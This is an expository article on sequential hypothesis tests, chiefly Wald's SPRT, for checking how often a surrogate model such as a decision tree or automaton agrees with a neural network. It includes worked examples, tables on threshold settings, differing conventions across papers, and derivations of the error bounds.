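# Sequential hypothesis tests for checking agreement between a surrogate model and a neural network

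## What does it mean for a surrogate to agree with a neural network?

A surrogate model is a simpler model that imitates a neural network's outputs and that people study or use in the network's place. The imitation is seldom perfect, so anyone relying on a surrogate needs to know how often its outputs match the network's. A direct way to check is with a sequential hypothesis test, which runs both models on randomly drawn inputs, counts the matches and mismatches, and stops once the count is decisive. The best-known such test, Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), compares how well two rival hypotheses fit the results so far after every input. Before starting any such test, the tester has to define what counts as agreement and over which inputs.

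### Why people build surrogates

A neural network computes its output from many numerical weights, and a person can learn very little about how the network will behave by reading them. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) describes the usual workaround, which is to treat the network as a "teacher" and train a second model, the surrogate, to reproduce its answers. The surrogate is chosen from a class of models that people can inspect. Training balances closeness to the teacher against the surrogate's complexity, since a surrogate as complicated as the network would be no easier to read.

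Decision trees have long been used as surrogates. A decision tree sends each input left or right at a series of simple tests until it reaches a leaf, which carries a label. Craven and Shavlik (1995), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, grew such trees with TREPAN, an algorithm that queries a trained network and builds the tree from its outputs. More recently, Dmitruka (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, trained a tree of depth 18 with 100 leaves to imitate a neural network that switches power grid connections. The tree picked the same action as the network in 78.3% of the test states, and the network's action was among the tree's three highest-ranked actions in 99.9%. A random forest of 100 trees, with 190,628 nodes in all, matched the network's first choice only 63.3% of the time, so a larger surrogate does not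 necessarily agree more often.

For networks that read sequences, the classic surrogate is a finite automaton. It has a fixed set of states, moves between them as it reads each input symbol, and accepts the sequence if it ends in a state marked as accepting. For example, an automaton with two states can recognise sequences with an even number of a's. Many papers extract such automata from recurrent networks, which also read their input one symbol at a time. Da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, studied languages with brackets nested to arbitrary depth, which no finite automaton can recognise. Their surrogates are grammars and tree automata, and their method needs only a yes or no from the network for each sequence, so it also works on transformers.

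A surrogate can give people a model they can reason about exactly. In *Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used automata with a few registers for storing numbers as surrogates for networks that classify numerical sequences. One of their automata recognises an uptrend in share prices, defined by successively higher peaks and troughs. An algorithm can determine whether some small change to a given price series would alter such an automaton's classification. This result is guaranteed only for the automaton, and how far it carries over to the network depends on how often the two agree.

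### Agreement as a coin flip

Let N be the network, S the surrogate and x an input. The agreement indicator is

A(x) = 1 if S(x) = N(x), and A(x) = 0 otherwise.

An input with A(x) = 0 is a counterexample. To get from single inputs to one overall number, one needs a reference distribution D, which fixes how likely each input is to come up in a random draw. The agreement probability is then

p = Pr[S(x) = N(x)], with x drawn from D.

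Much of the literature calls this agreement fidelity. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) studies how an attacker could copy a model that runs on somebody else's server. It defines fidelity for any measure of similarity between outputs, then settles on label agreement, which means that both models rank the same class first. This measure is coarse. As Burger (2026) points out in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, network probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 give the same label, so a surrogate can match every label and still be far off on the network's confidence.

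Neither model has to behave randomly for p to make sense. Given the same x, a decision tree always returns the same label, and so does an ordinary classifier network. The chance comes entirely from the drawing of x. If the inputs on which the models agree make up a share p of D, each fresh draw gives A(x) = 1 with probability p, whatever the earlier draws gave. The results are flips of a coin with an unknown bias, and the number K of agreements in n draws follows the binomial distribution:

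Pr[K = k] = C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k draws out of n. The picture requires independent draws from one unchanging D, and two models that stay fixed in the meantime. A surrogate that somebody retrains halfway through is a new coin.

Counting agreements on a sample of inputs gives an estimate of p, which can be inaccurate. For example, a surrogate with a true p of only 0.90 will match the network on at least 95 of 100 random inputs about 6% of the time. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) defines fidelity as the fraction of test items on which a decision tree reproduces the network's label. If only those test items matter, D is the uniform distribution over them and this fraction is exactly p, so no hypothesis test is needed. Usually, though, D covers far more inputs than anyone can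 run.

Changing D can change p even when both models stay the same, so a value of p means little unless D is known. *AtomEx* (Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) built a surrogate for each class of an image classifier that adds up points for visible parts such as wheels or windows. On the main test images, these surrogates matched the network's yes-or-no decision about 99% of the time, with equal weight on the images the network accepts and those it rejects. Most of the rejected images were easy because they looked nothing like the target class. When the rejected images came only from the five classes nearest to the target in the network's output layer, agreement fell to 67% for beagles and 85% for school buses. If the same equal weighting applies there, the beagle surrogate agreed with the network on only about a third of these rejected images.

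### Numbers instead of labels

Many networks output a number, such as a price, and two models will almost never produce the same number down to the last decimal. The natural remedy is to count outputs as agreeing when they lie within a tolerance of each other. Fan, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference*, put this into a definition. They worked with simulations of physical systems such as vehicles, and their surrogates predict by how wide a margin a simulated run satisfies a safety rule. If the rule is that a signal must stay below 0.5, the number to predict is the smallest gap between the signal and 0.5 during the run. A model is a (δ, ε)-probabilistic surrogate if its prediction lies within δ of the simulated value with probability at least 1 − ε over randomly drawn system parameters. Applied to a network,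 and with τ for the tolerance because δ has another meaning in the SPRT, the condition reads

Pr[ |S(x) − N(x)| ≤ τ ] ≥ 1 − ε, with x drawn from D.

The event in the brackets either happens or does not, so it can replace S(x) = N(x) in the agreement indicator. The coin-flip analysis then applies unchanged, and the surrogate qualifies exactly when p ≥ 1 − ε. The simulations of Fan and colleagues are deterministic once the parameters are set, so their only randomness also comes from the draw.

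The published definition requires only that some δ exist, and for any ε above zero, a large enough δ always exists. The condition is therefore meaningful only if the user fixes the tolerance beforehand. A tolerance also discards information, since an error slightly larger than τ counts the same as one a hundred times τ. Burger instead averages the squared difference between the two outputs, which preserves the size of the errors but no longer gives a binary outcome for each comparison.

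### Agreement is not accuracy

The agreement probability is the probability that the surrogate and the network give the same output, whether or not that output is correct. If the network labels a husky as a wolf, a surrogate in perfect agreement makes the same mistake. Jagielski and colleagues observe that agreement and accuracy conflict as goals whenever the network is imperfect, because a faithful copy has to reproduce errors that an accurate model has to avoid.

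If the surrogate and the network predict the same label with probability p over D, their accuracies over D can differ by at most 1 − p, because they are both right or both wrong wherever they agree. If the network is right on 90% of inputs and p is 0.95, the surrogate is right on between 85% and 95%. Other measures of closeness can allow much larger differences in accuracy.

*Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) shows that a surrogate can agree closely with a neural network and still predict the true outcomes less accurately than the network does. On a dataset of medical insurance costs, Eshbaugh trained a neural network, a linear model of the true costs, and a linear surrogate that imitates the network's predictions. Eshbaugh measured fit with R², which is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a model no better than always guessing the average. The surrogate fitted the network's predictions with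 an R² of 0.92. On the true costs, its R² was only 0.67, compared with 0.87 for the network and 0.78 for the linear model of the true costs.

Part of this was inevitable, because least squares finds the linear model with the smallest squared error on its training data. A linear model fitted to anything else, including the network's predictions, cannot have a smaller error on that data. The size of the gap is more interesting. A reader who took 0.92 to mean that the surrogate predicts costs nearly as well as the network would have done better by fitting a linear model directly to the data.

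Eshbaugh's experiment on California house prices gives stronger evidence that a surrogate's fit to a network can barely change even when the network becomes much less accurate. The training data came from the middle 80% of the income range, and Eshbaugh evaluated the models on that range and on the poorest and richest tenths. The surrogate fit the network about equally well in the middle and in the richest tenth, with an R² of about 0.65 in both. Yet its typical error on the true prices was 0.199 larger than the network's in the middle and 0.086 smaller in the richest tenth. This reversal happened because the network's own error rose from 0.52 in the middle to 0.93 in the richest tenth.

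A test of agreement compares only the outputs of the two models, so it avoids the work of labeling data. Without true labels, however, it cannot detect an error that both models share, so accuracy requires a separate measurement.

### From measuring to testing

Ideally, a test would show that S and N agree on every input. This is usually infeasible with query access alone, where the tester can choose inputs and see outputs but not the weights. A network that reads sequences of any length has infinitely many possible inputs, and finite input spaces are hardly better. Jagielski and colleagues describe two-layer networks of width 3k whose output is zero except on a fraction of inputs as small as 1 in m^k, where m is the number of values each input feature can take. With 8-bit pixels (m = 256) and k = 10, the network is only 30 neurons wide and the fraction is about 1 in 10^24. Until a query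 uses one of those inputs, the network is indistinguishable from a surrogate that always returns zero.

The remaining statistical question is whether p is at least as high as some target agreement θ, say 0.95. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes the general case for framing such questions statistically. Its title refers to a brain-imaging study in which standard methods found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The paper argues that explanations of networks are surrogates that researchers fit to finite samples, and that a score needs a statement of its uncertainty and a test against an explicit alternative.

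A hypothesis here is a claim about the unknown p. H0 is the hypothesis that the surrogate agrees with the network often enough, and H1 is the hypothesis that it agrees too rarely. The test may reject a good surrogate after an unlucky run of counterexamples, or accept a bad one after a lucky run of matches. The user bounds the probability of the first error by α and of the second by β. For someone about to rely on the surrogate, β usually matters more, because a wrongful rejection leads to little more than another round of training. Most textbooks call these type I and type II errors respectively, but Fan and colleagues use "type I" for accepting a false hypothesis.

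The simplest design is a fixed-size test, where the number of draws is set in advance. Hong and colleagues use a target of 0.95 and draw 600 fresh inputs. The surrogate passes this part of their check if at most 30 of them are counterexamples. A surrogate with p below 0.90 then has at most a 0.05 probability of passing, but one that exactly meets the target, with p at 0.95, fails nearly half the time.

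A fixed-size test can also be wasteful. If the first 100 draws already contain 31 counterexamples, the surrogate can no longer pass, and the other 500 draws cannot change the verdict. A sequential test checks the evidence after every draw and stops when there is enough of it, so clear cases tend to end early and borderline ones run long. However, someone who applies a fixed-size criterion after every draw and stops at the first favourable result has a much higher chance of a wrong verdict than the stated error probability. A sequential test therefore needs a stopping rule designed for repeated checking.

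## How does the sequential probability ratio test reach a decision?

The SPRT began with a problem about naval shells. QuantEcon's online lecture *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* reprints Friedman's account of it. During World War II, the US Navy compared two projectile designs by firing them in pairs and recording which one did better. The standard advice was to fix the number of firings, say 1,000, and to call design A superior if it won more than 53% of them and inferior if it won fewer than 47%. Captain Garret Schuyler thought this was wasteful, since a seasoned ordnance officer would often see the answer long before the last round. Friedman and W. Allen Wallis, analysts at Columbia University's Statistical Research Group, worked on the problem without fully solving it, then told Abraham Wald about it.

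The encyclopedia article *Sequential Analysis* names Dodge and Romig's 1929 double sampling schemes as an important precursor. In these schemes, a factory inspector takes a second sample only if the first is inconclusive. Wald went further and allowed a decision after every observation. The US government restricted the work during the war, and Wald then published the theory in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945).

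### The rule, step by step

The tester first chooses four numbers: the target agreement θ, the error bounds α (for rejecting a good surrogate) and β (for accepting a bad one), and a margin δ. The margin sets one value above the target, p0 = θ + δ, and one below it, p1 = θ − δ.

*Statistical Model Checking* (Legay and Delahaye, 2010), a survey of methods that judge a system from random simulations, explains that the test needs the margin δ because no test can keep both kinds of error rare without one. The probability of acceptance changes gradually with p, so it cannot jump from at most β just below θ to at least 1 − α at θ. The usual solution is to test H0: p ≥ p0 against H1: p ≤ p1, with no guarantee about errors for a surrogate whose p lies in the indifference region between p1 and p0.

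After n draws with k agreements, the likelihood ratio is

L = [p1^k · (1 − p1)^(n − k)] / [p0^k · (1 − p0)^(n − k)].

The numerator is the probability of the observed results if p = p1, and the denominator is their probability if p = p0. Each hypothesis covers a range of values for p, but the formula uses only the endpoints p0 and p1, which are the hardest values to tell apart. A ratio below 1 is evidence that the surrogate is good, and a ratio above 1 is evidence that it is bad.

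The ratio starts at 1, because without data neither hypothesis has an advantage, and each draw updates it with one multiplication. An agreement multiplies it by p1/p0, which is slightly less than 1, and a disagreement multiplies it by (1 − p1)/(1 − p0), which is greater than 1. The test accepts H0 once the ratio is at or below β/(1 − α), rejects H0 once it is at or above (1 − β)/α, and otherwise draws another input. Wald chose these thresholds because they keep the error probabilities approximately within α and β.

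In pseudocode, the whole test is short:

```
input: surrogate S, network N, distribution D, θ, δ, α, β

p0 = θ + δ
p1 = θ − δ
ratio = 1

repeat:
    draw x from D, independently of all earlier draws
    if S(x) = N(x):
        ratio = ratio · p1 / p0
    else:
        ratio = ratio · (1 − p1) / (1 − p0)

    if ratio ≤ β / (1 − α):
        accept H0 and stop
    if ratio ≥ (1 − β) / α:
        reject H0 and stop
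```

Both p0 and p1 must lie strictly between 0 and 1, so if the target is 0.99, δ must be below 0.01. The sum α + β must be below 1 so that the acceptance threshold lies below the rejection threshold. Under these conditions, the loop ends with probability 1, but no fixed number of draws is certain to be enough.

Pham, Li and Sun (2020) apply almost the same loop to neural networks in *SOCRATES*, a software platform for analysing them. Their test checks how often a network's output satisfies a stated property, such as never giving a certain label to inputs in a certain range. Replacing "the output satisfies the property" with "S(x) = N(x)" turns it into a test of agreement. Their one extra step is to discard any draw outside the range that the property covers. A tester can do the same with a surrogate meant for only some inputs. The reference distribution is then D restricted to those inputs,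 and the discarded draws leave the ratio unchanged.

### The ratio as a random walk

The test is easier to picture in logarithms, which turn the multiplications into additions. The logarithm of the ratio starts at 0. Each agreement adds ln(p1/p0), a small negative number, and each disagreement adds ln((1 − p1)/(1 − p0)), which is positive and, for a high target, much larger in magnitude. Since the draws are random, the running total is a random walk. The test stops when the walk reaches or crosses either the lower barrier at ln(β/(1 − α)) or the upper barrier at ln((1 − β)/α).

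The algorithm in QuantEcon's lecture uses this form. Working with logarithms also avoids a rounding problem that arises when a program multiplies out the numerator and denominator of L separately. With agreement near 95%, both would round to zero in ordinary floating-point arithmetic after about 4,000 draws.

The walk's position depends only on the number of agreements and disagreements so far. After 100 draws with three disagreements, it is in the same place whether the disagreements all came in the first ten draws or were spread evenly. Their order can still affect the verdict, because an early cluster of disagreements may push the walk over the upper barrier before later agreements can lower it.

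### A worked run

Pham and colleagues give an example with θ = 0.95, δ = 0.005 and α = β = 0.05. These settings give p0 = 0.955 and p1 = 0.945, and the steps are

- for an agreement, ln(0.945/0.955) = −0.0105
- for a disagreement, ln(0.055/0.045) = +0.2007

The thresholds on the ratio are 0.05/0.95 = 1/19 and 0.95/0.05 = 19. The test therefore stops once the results are 19 times as probable under one of the two values of p as under the other. On the logarithmic scale, the thresholds are −2.944 and +2.944.

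The fastest possible acceptance takes 280 agreements in a row, since 2.944 divided by the unrounded step of 0.010526 is 279.7, while the fastest possible rejection takes 15 disagreements in a row. Acceptance takes longer because surrogates at p0 and p1 both agree with the network almost all the time, so one more agreement hardly distinguishes them. A disagreement is 22% more probable under p1 than under p0 and moves the walk about 19 times as far as an agreement does.

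Each disagreement therefore raises the number of agreements needed for acceptance by about 19. A surrogate that disagrees once near the start needs 299 agreements to be accepted, or 300 draws in all. Pham and colleagues report that their test accepted H0 after 300 samples. Under this rule, their network must have satisfied the property 299 times and violated it once. The violation must have come within the first 280 samples, or the test would have stopped earlier.

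In a slower run, the first 100 draws might contain three disagreements, which puts the log ratio at −0.42. Five disagreements in the next 100 draws leave it at about −0.42, because 95 agreements and five disagreements nearly cancel out. Two more disagreements by draw 300 bring it to −1.05. If every later draw is an agreement, the log ratio reaches the lower barrier at draw 481, with ten disagreements in total. If instead every tenth draw from the start is a disagreement, the test rejects at draw 280.

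### Two parallel lines

Because only the counts matter, the tester can work out the whole rule before drawing a single input. Let d be the number of disagreements, a the size of the downward step and b the size of the upward step. After n draws the log ratio is

b·d − a·(n − d) = (a + b)·d − a·n.

Setting this equal to each barrier and solving for d gives two straight lines:

- accept if d ≤ s·n − h1
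- reject if d ≥ s·n + h2

where

s = a/(a + b), h1 = ln((1 − α)/β)/(a + b), h2 = ln((1 − β)/α)/(a + b).

The lines are parallel because they share the slope s. In the worked example, s is about 0.0498, and h1 and h2 are both about 13.9. The table shows where the lines fall after various numbers of draws.

| Draws so far | Accept if disagreements are at most | Reject if disagreements are at least |
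|---|---|---|
| 100 | (cannot accept yet) | 19 |
| 300 | 1 | 29 |
| 500 | 10 | 39 |
| 1,000 | 35 | 64 |
| 5,000 | 235 | 264 |

The slope is the rate of disagreement at which the walk has no tendency to move either way. It lies between 1 − p0 = 0.045 and 1 − p1 = 0.055, very near 1 − θ = 0.05. The walk tends to drift towards acceptance if the surrogate disagrees less often than this, and towards rejection if it disagrees more often.

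The lines stay about 28 disagreements apart, but that gap shrinks as a share of the draws. After 1,000 draws, the test accepts a surrogate with an observed disagreement rate of 3.5% and rejects one with a rate of 6.4%. After 5,000 draws, those rates are 4.7% and 5.3%. The observed rate must therefore be much further from the target for an early decision than for a later one.

Quality control has long used the same chart, counting defective items instead of disagreements. Accendo Reliability, a website for reliability engineers, gives an example in which a good lot has 1% defective items and a bad one has 5%, with α = 0.05 and β = 0.10. Its formulas give a slope of about 0.025 and intercepts of about 1.4 for acceptance and 1.8 for rejection, so a lot without any defects passes after 55 items. That is far fewer than the 280 inputs in the surrogate example, mainly because 1% and 5% are much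 easier to tell apart than 4.5% and 5.5%. The two intercepts differ because α and β are unequal.

### Changing one setting at a time

The next table starts from the worked example and changes a single setting in each row.

| Settings | Straight agreements to accept | Straight disagreements to reject | Agreements that offset one disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.95, δ = 0.005, α = β = 0.05 | 280 | 15 | 19 |
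| θ raised to 0.99 | 292 | 3 | 109 |
| δ raised to 0.01 | 140 | 8 | 19 |
| α lowered to 0.01 | 284 | 23 | 19 |
| β lowered to 0.01 | 433 | 15 | 19 |

Raising θ increases the effect of each disagreement on the ratio. At a target of 0.99, a good surrogate should disagree with the network at most once in 200 draws and a bad one at least three times, so each disagreement triples the ratio. A surrogate that never disagrees needs only slightly more draws to be accepted than at the lower target.

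Pham and colleagues showed the effect on real networks by running their test on 2,494 tasks, each of which paired a network with a property. They kept δ, α and β as in the worked example. The test accepted H0 in 2,368 tasks at θ = 0.90, in 2,341 at 0.95 and in 2,280 at 0.99, so most tasks evidently had a p high enough for all three targets. For one property of a family of small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, however, all 36 networks passed at 0.95 but only 14 passed at 0.99, a difference that testing only at 0.95 would have missed.

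Doubling δ approximately halves the evidence needed in both directions, because the two values of p are further apart and each result distinguishes better between them. It also widens the indifference region. With δ = 0.01, the test's guarantees do not cover surrogates with p between 0.94 and 0.96, whereas the original region ran from 0.945 to 0.955. The slope of the two lines hardly changes.

Changing the error bounds moves the barriers but doesn't change the size of the steps. Lowering α mostly moves the upper barrier, so the test needs more evidence to reject, while lowering β mostly moves the lower barrier, so it needs more to accept. Someone mainly concerned about relying on a bad surrogate should therefore lower β, although tests of good surrogates will then take longer. In the example, reducing β from 0.05 to 0.01 raises the minimum for acceptance from 280 draws to 433, and the minimum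 for rejection stays at 15.

The tester has to fix all four settings before the first draw. If the tester widens δ or raises β because the walk has stayed near a barrier, the settings depend on the data and the error bounds no longer apply.

### Papers that write the test differently

Papers differ in which hypothesis they call H0 and which likelihood they put in the numerator of the ratio, so anyone who copies the SPRT from a paper should check its conventions first. *Statistical Model Checking based Analysis of Biological Networks* (2018) follows the convention used here, in which H0 is the hypothesis that the probability is high enough and the test accepts H0 when the ratio is low. *Statistical Model Checking for Hyperproperties* (2019), which deals with properties that relate several runs of a system, uses H0 for the lower probability and H1 for the higher one. Wrongly rejecting H0 then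 means accepting a bad system, so the bound on that error corresponds to β here, and the bound on wrongly accepting H0 corresponds to α.

Turning the ratio upside down requires more care. If R = 1/L is the probability of the results under p0 divided by their probability under p1, each threshold also has to become its reciprocal, and the inequalities reverse:

- accept the surrogate if R ≥ (1 − α)/β
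- reject it if R ≤ α/(1 − β)

*A Probabilistic Temporal Logic with Frequency Operators and Its Model Checking* (2011) inverts the ratio but keeps the original thresholds, accepting H0 when R exceeds (1 − β)/α. This is harmless when α and β are equal. But with α = 0.05 and β = 0.01, the printed rule accepts at 19.8, when the correct threshold is 95. The test could then accept bad systems up to about 5% of the time, instead of the 1% the user asked for.

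In a standard survey, Legay and Delahaye define the ratio as it is defined here, with p1 in the numerator, but they accept H0 when the ratio is high and H1 when it is low, presumably by mistake. A program that followed their rule would reject a surrogate after 280 straight agreements and accept one after 15 straight disagreements.

Texts on quality control usually let p stand for the fraction of defective items. Teaching notes from Government Arts College, Coimbatore, for example, use H0 for a good lot, so p0 is below p1. They call α the producer's risk, since the producer loses when an inspector rejects a good lot, and β the consumer's risk. Subtracting each p from 1 converts defect rates to agreement levels, so 0.045 and 0.055 become 0.955 and 0.945. The likelihood ratio does not change.

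Two quick checks catch all of these differences. First, an agreement must move the ratio towards the threshold for accepting the surrogate. Second, lowering the allowed probability of accepting a bad surrogate, whichever symbol the paper uses for it, must move that threshold much further away. The 2011 rule passes the first check but fails the second, because lowering β from 0.05 to 0.01 moves its acceptance threshold only from 19 to 19.8.

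## What do the error bounds guarantee?

Wald's thresholds keep the SPRT's error rates only approximately within α and β, so one of the two rates can slightly exceed its bound. A short proof bounds the excess and gives slightly wider thresholds that remove it. Neither pair of thresholds controls which verdict the test reaches on surrogates in the indifference region or determines the probability that a particular verdict is right.

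### Wald's inequalities

The tester chooses target error rates α and β. The test's actual error rates are α′, the probability of rejecting a surrogate with p = p0, and β′, the probability of accepting one with p = p1. The threshold for rejection is U = (1 − β)/α, and the threshold for acceptance is V = β/(1 − α).

Each run of the test follows a path, which is a sequence of agreements and disagreements that ends when the likelihood ratio reaches U or V. In the running example (θ = 0.95, δ = 0.005, α = β = 0.05), the shortest accepting path is 280 agreements in a row. Its probability is 0.955^280, about 2.5 in a million, if p = p0, and 0.945^280, about 0.13 in a million, if p = p1. The second probability is just under 1/19 of the first. It can't be more than 1/19, because the likelihood ratio is the second probability divided by the first, and the test accepts only when this ratio is at or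 below V = 1/19.

The same comparison works for every path that ends in a verdict:

- on a rejecting path, Pr[path | p1] ≥ U · Pr[path | p0]
- on an accepting path, Pr[path | p1] ≤ V · Pr[path | p0]

Now add up the first inequality over all rejecting paths. The left side becomes the total probability of rejection when p = p1, which is 1 − β′, and the right side becomes U · α′. Adding up the second inequality over all accepting paths works the same way. The results are

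1 − β′ ≥ U · α′

β′ ≤ V · (1 − α′).

Since 1 − β′ and 1 − α′ are at most 1, it follows that

α′ ≤ 1/U = α/(1 − β) and β′ ≤ V = β/(1 − α).

With α = β = 0.05, both limits are 0.05/0.95, or 5.26%. The two rates cannot both be that high, however. Multiplying out the two summed inequalities and adding them together gives

α′ + β′ ≤ α + β.

At most one error rate can therefore exceed its bound, and the other must then fall short by at least as much.

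Lauritzen (2004), in *More on the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, gives this proof for general data. The proof requires the test to end with probability 1, so that the probabilities of acceptance and rejection add up to 1. Lauritzen derives this from the law of large numbers. The average step of the log ratio is negative under p0 and positive under p1, so the walk eventually reaches a barrier. For agreement tests, a cruder argument covers every p above zero. In the running example, 560 agreements in a row take the walk from anywhere between the barriers to the lower one. Each block of 560 draws has the same positive chance of being such a run, so the walk reaches a barrier with probability 1. If p is zero, the test rejects after 15 draws.

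### Overshoot

The inequalities would be equalities if the ratio always stopped exactly on a threshold. It usually jumps past the threshold, by a distance called the overshoot. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) identifies overshoot as the reason the true error rates differ from the ones the tester chose.

*Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, gives an exact version of the first inequality. The quotient α′/(1 − β′) equals the average of 1/L over runs that end in rejection when p = p1, where L is the final likelihood ratio. A larger overshoot makes 1/L smaller, so wrongful rejections are rarer than the threshold alone implies.

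In the running example, the last step before a rejection is always a disagreement, which multiplies the ratio by 1.22, so the final ratio lies between 19 and 23.2. The last step before an acceptance is an agreement, which lowers the ratio by about 1%, so the final ratio lies between 1/19.2 and 1/19. Together these ranges put α′ between 4.1% and 5.0% and β′ between 4.9% and 5.1%, both below the limit of 5.26%.

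Overshoot matters more at higher targets. At θ = 0.99, each disagreement triples the ratio, so a rejection can leave it anywhere from 19 to 57. This could lower α′ to 1.7% and raise β′ to nearly 5.2%. The test would then reject good surrogates less often than the tester specified and accept bad ones slightly more often. Unequal bounds can push β′ further above β. If the tester sets α = 0.20 to make rejection easy, and β = 0.05, the limit on β′ is 0.05/0.80, or 6.25%.

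Lorden proved an upper limit on the average overshoot of a random walk. Bartroff and Tartakovsky use this limit to bound the error rates from below. It equals the average squared upward step (counting downward steps as zero) divided by the average step. For agreement tests, the limit is too loose to be useful. In the running example, with p = p1, it allows an average overshoot of 2.0 on the logarithmic scale, although the overshoot can't exceed the largest upward step, which is at most 0.2. Lorden's limit is valuable when steps have no maximum size, as with normally distributed measurements.

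### Thresholds that keep the bounds exactly

The proof also shows how to get rid of the excess. It gave α′ ≤ 1/U and β′ ≤ V for any thresholds, so the tester can simply choose U = 1/α and V = β. The test then

- accepts H0 if the ratio is at or below β
- rejects H0 if the ratio is at or above 1/α

and it satisfies α′ ≤ α and β′ ≤ β without any approximation. In the pseudocode, only the two threshold conditions change.

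With α = β = 0.05, changing the thresholds from 1/19 and 19 to 1/20 and 20 raises the minimum number of straight agreements needed to accept from 280 to 285. The minimum number of straight disagreements needed to reject stays at 15. Because the increase is so small, there is little reason not to use the wider thresholds when somebody else will rely on the stated error bounds.

Fischer and Ramdas (2024), in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*, call this version Wald's conservative SPRT. They justify it with Ville's inequality, a result about fair games. If p = p0, the likelihood ratio behaves like the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 and makes fair bets. In the running example, the expected factor for the next draw is

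0.955 · (0.945/0.955) + 0.045 · (0.055/0.045) = 0.945 + 0.055 = 1.

By Ville's inequality, the probability that such a gambler's wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α, however long the game goes on. The bound on wrongful rejections therefore holds even if the tester runs out of time and leaves some tests undecided. If p = p1, the inverted ratio is also the wealth of a gambler in a fair game, so the same argument gives the matching bound on wrongful acceptances.

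Many users nevertheless rely on the approximate thresholds. Fischer and Ramdas point out that two R packages apply them by default. The online course notes *Wald's Sequential Probability Ratio Test* state as a theorem that the approximate thresholds give an α′ of at most α and a β′ of at most β, but the inequalities guarantee only that the sum α′ + β′ is at most α + β.

In practice, the approximate thresholds often give true error rates below the chosen ones, as they did when Fischer and Ramdas simulated tests on normally distributed data. Their method, called boosting, scales up the ratio before each draw by as much as the error bounds allow, given that any overshoot would be wasted. Boosting kept both bounds and needed fewer samples than the approximate test in every simulation they ran. The savings are smaller for yes-or-no data. In an example based on election audits, where each ballot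 moves the evidence only a little, boosting saved only a few samples.

### From two values of p to all of them

The bounds above are for surrogates whose p is exactly p0 or p1. They also hold for every p ≥ p0 and every p ≤ p1, because raising p never makes acceptance less likely.

To see why, suppose a computer simulates each comparison by picking a random number between 0 and 1 and recording an agreement if the number is below p. If it uses the same random numbers for two surrogates, one with p = 0.955 and one with p = 0.97, the second agrees with the network whenever the first does. Only the second agrees when the number falls between 0.955 and 0.97. After any number of draws, the second surrogate therefore has no more disagreements than the first.

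The test accepts or rejects when the number of disagreements reaches one of two rising lines. If the first surrogate reaches the acceptance line, the second must have reached it by then and cannot have reached the rejection line earlier. So every set of random numbers that leads the test to accept the first surrogate also leads it to accept the second. If the draws are independent, the probability of rejection is therefore at most α′ for every p ≥ p0, and by the same argument the probability of acceptance is at most β′ for every p ≤ p1. Fischer and Ramdas prove a similar extension for their boosted test, where H0 is the hypothesis that the unknown quantity is low.

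### How the probability of acceptance depends on p

Wald also found a formula for the probability that the test accepts a surrogate with a given p, including those between p1 and p0. It uses the idea of a fair game again. The ratio itself is a fair game only if p = p0, but for almost any other p there is a nonzero power w such that the ratio raised to w is one. This w solves

p · (p1/p0)^w + (1 − p) · ((1 − p1)/(1 − p0))^w = 1.

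The game starts at 1, so its expected value at the end is also 1. If overshoot is negligible, it ends at V^w when the test accepts and at U^w when the test rejects. Setting the expected value equal to 1 and solving for the probability of acceptance gives

Pr[accept] ≈ (U^w − 1)/(U^w − V^w).

The solution is w = 1 at p = p0, where the formula gives 1 − α, and w = −1 at p = p1, where it gives β. At the one value of p where the walk has no drift, w is zero and the formula becomes 0/0. Its limit there is ln U/(ln U − ln V), which is one half when α = β. For the running example, the formula simplifies to 1/(1 + 19^(−w)).

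| True p | w | Probability of acceptance | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.940 | −1.92 | 0.4% | acceptance is rare |
| 0.945 (p1) | −1 | 5% | acceptance is rare |
| 0.9475 | −0.52 | 18% | none |
| 0.950 (θ) | −0.03 | 48% | none |
| 0.9525 | 0.48 | 80% | none |
| 0.955 (p0) | 1 | 95% | rejection is rare |
| 0.960 | 2.11 | 99.8% | rejection is rare |

The probability that a surrogate passes rises from 5% to 95% within one percentage point of agreement. Outside the indifference region, the error rates soon fall far below α and β. For example, a surrogate with p = 0.94 passes about once in 280 tests.

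### What "accept" means

A surrogate that exactly meets the target θ = 0.95 passes about half the time. One that misses it slightly, with p = 0.9475, still passes 18% of the time, more than three times β. An acceptance is therefore poor evidence that p is at least θ, and worse evidence that p is at least p0. The 5% bound supports only the claim that p is above p1 = 0.945. Likewise, a rejection supports the claim that p is below p0 = 0.955, not that the surrogate misses the target.

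A test can accept H0, the hypothesis that p ≥ p0, when p is below p0, so acceptance alone does not justify reporting that p ≥ p0. The test chooses between two hypotheses with a gap between them, and if a surrogate's p falls in that gap, both hypotheses are false. The test must still accept one of them unless it is allowed to answer "undecided".

In describing their algorithm, Pham and colleagues take acceptance to mean that the probability p is at least θ, with a confidence set by the parameters. In their worked example, they report the accepted hypothesis as p ≥ 0.955, but the example's settings support only p > 0.945. They also recommend setting θ closer to 1 for more confidence that a property holds. Raising θ requires a higher p but leaves the risk of wrongful acceptance at about β. A tester who wants more confidence in the same claim has to lower β.

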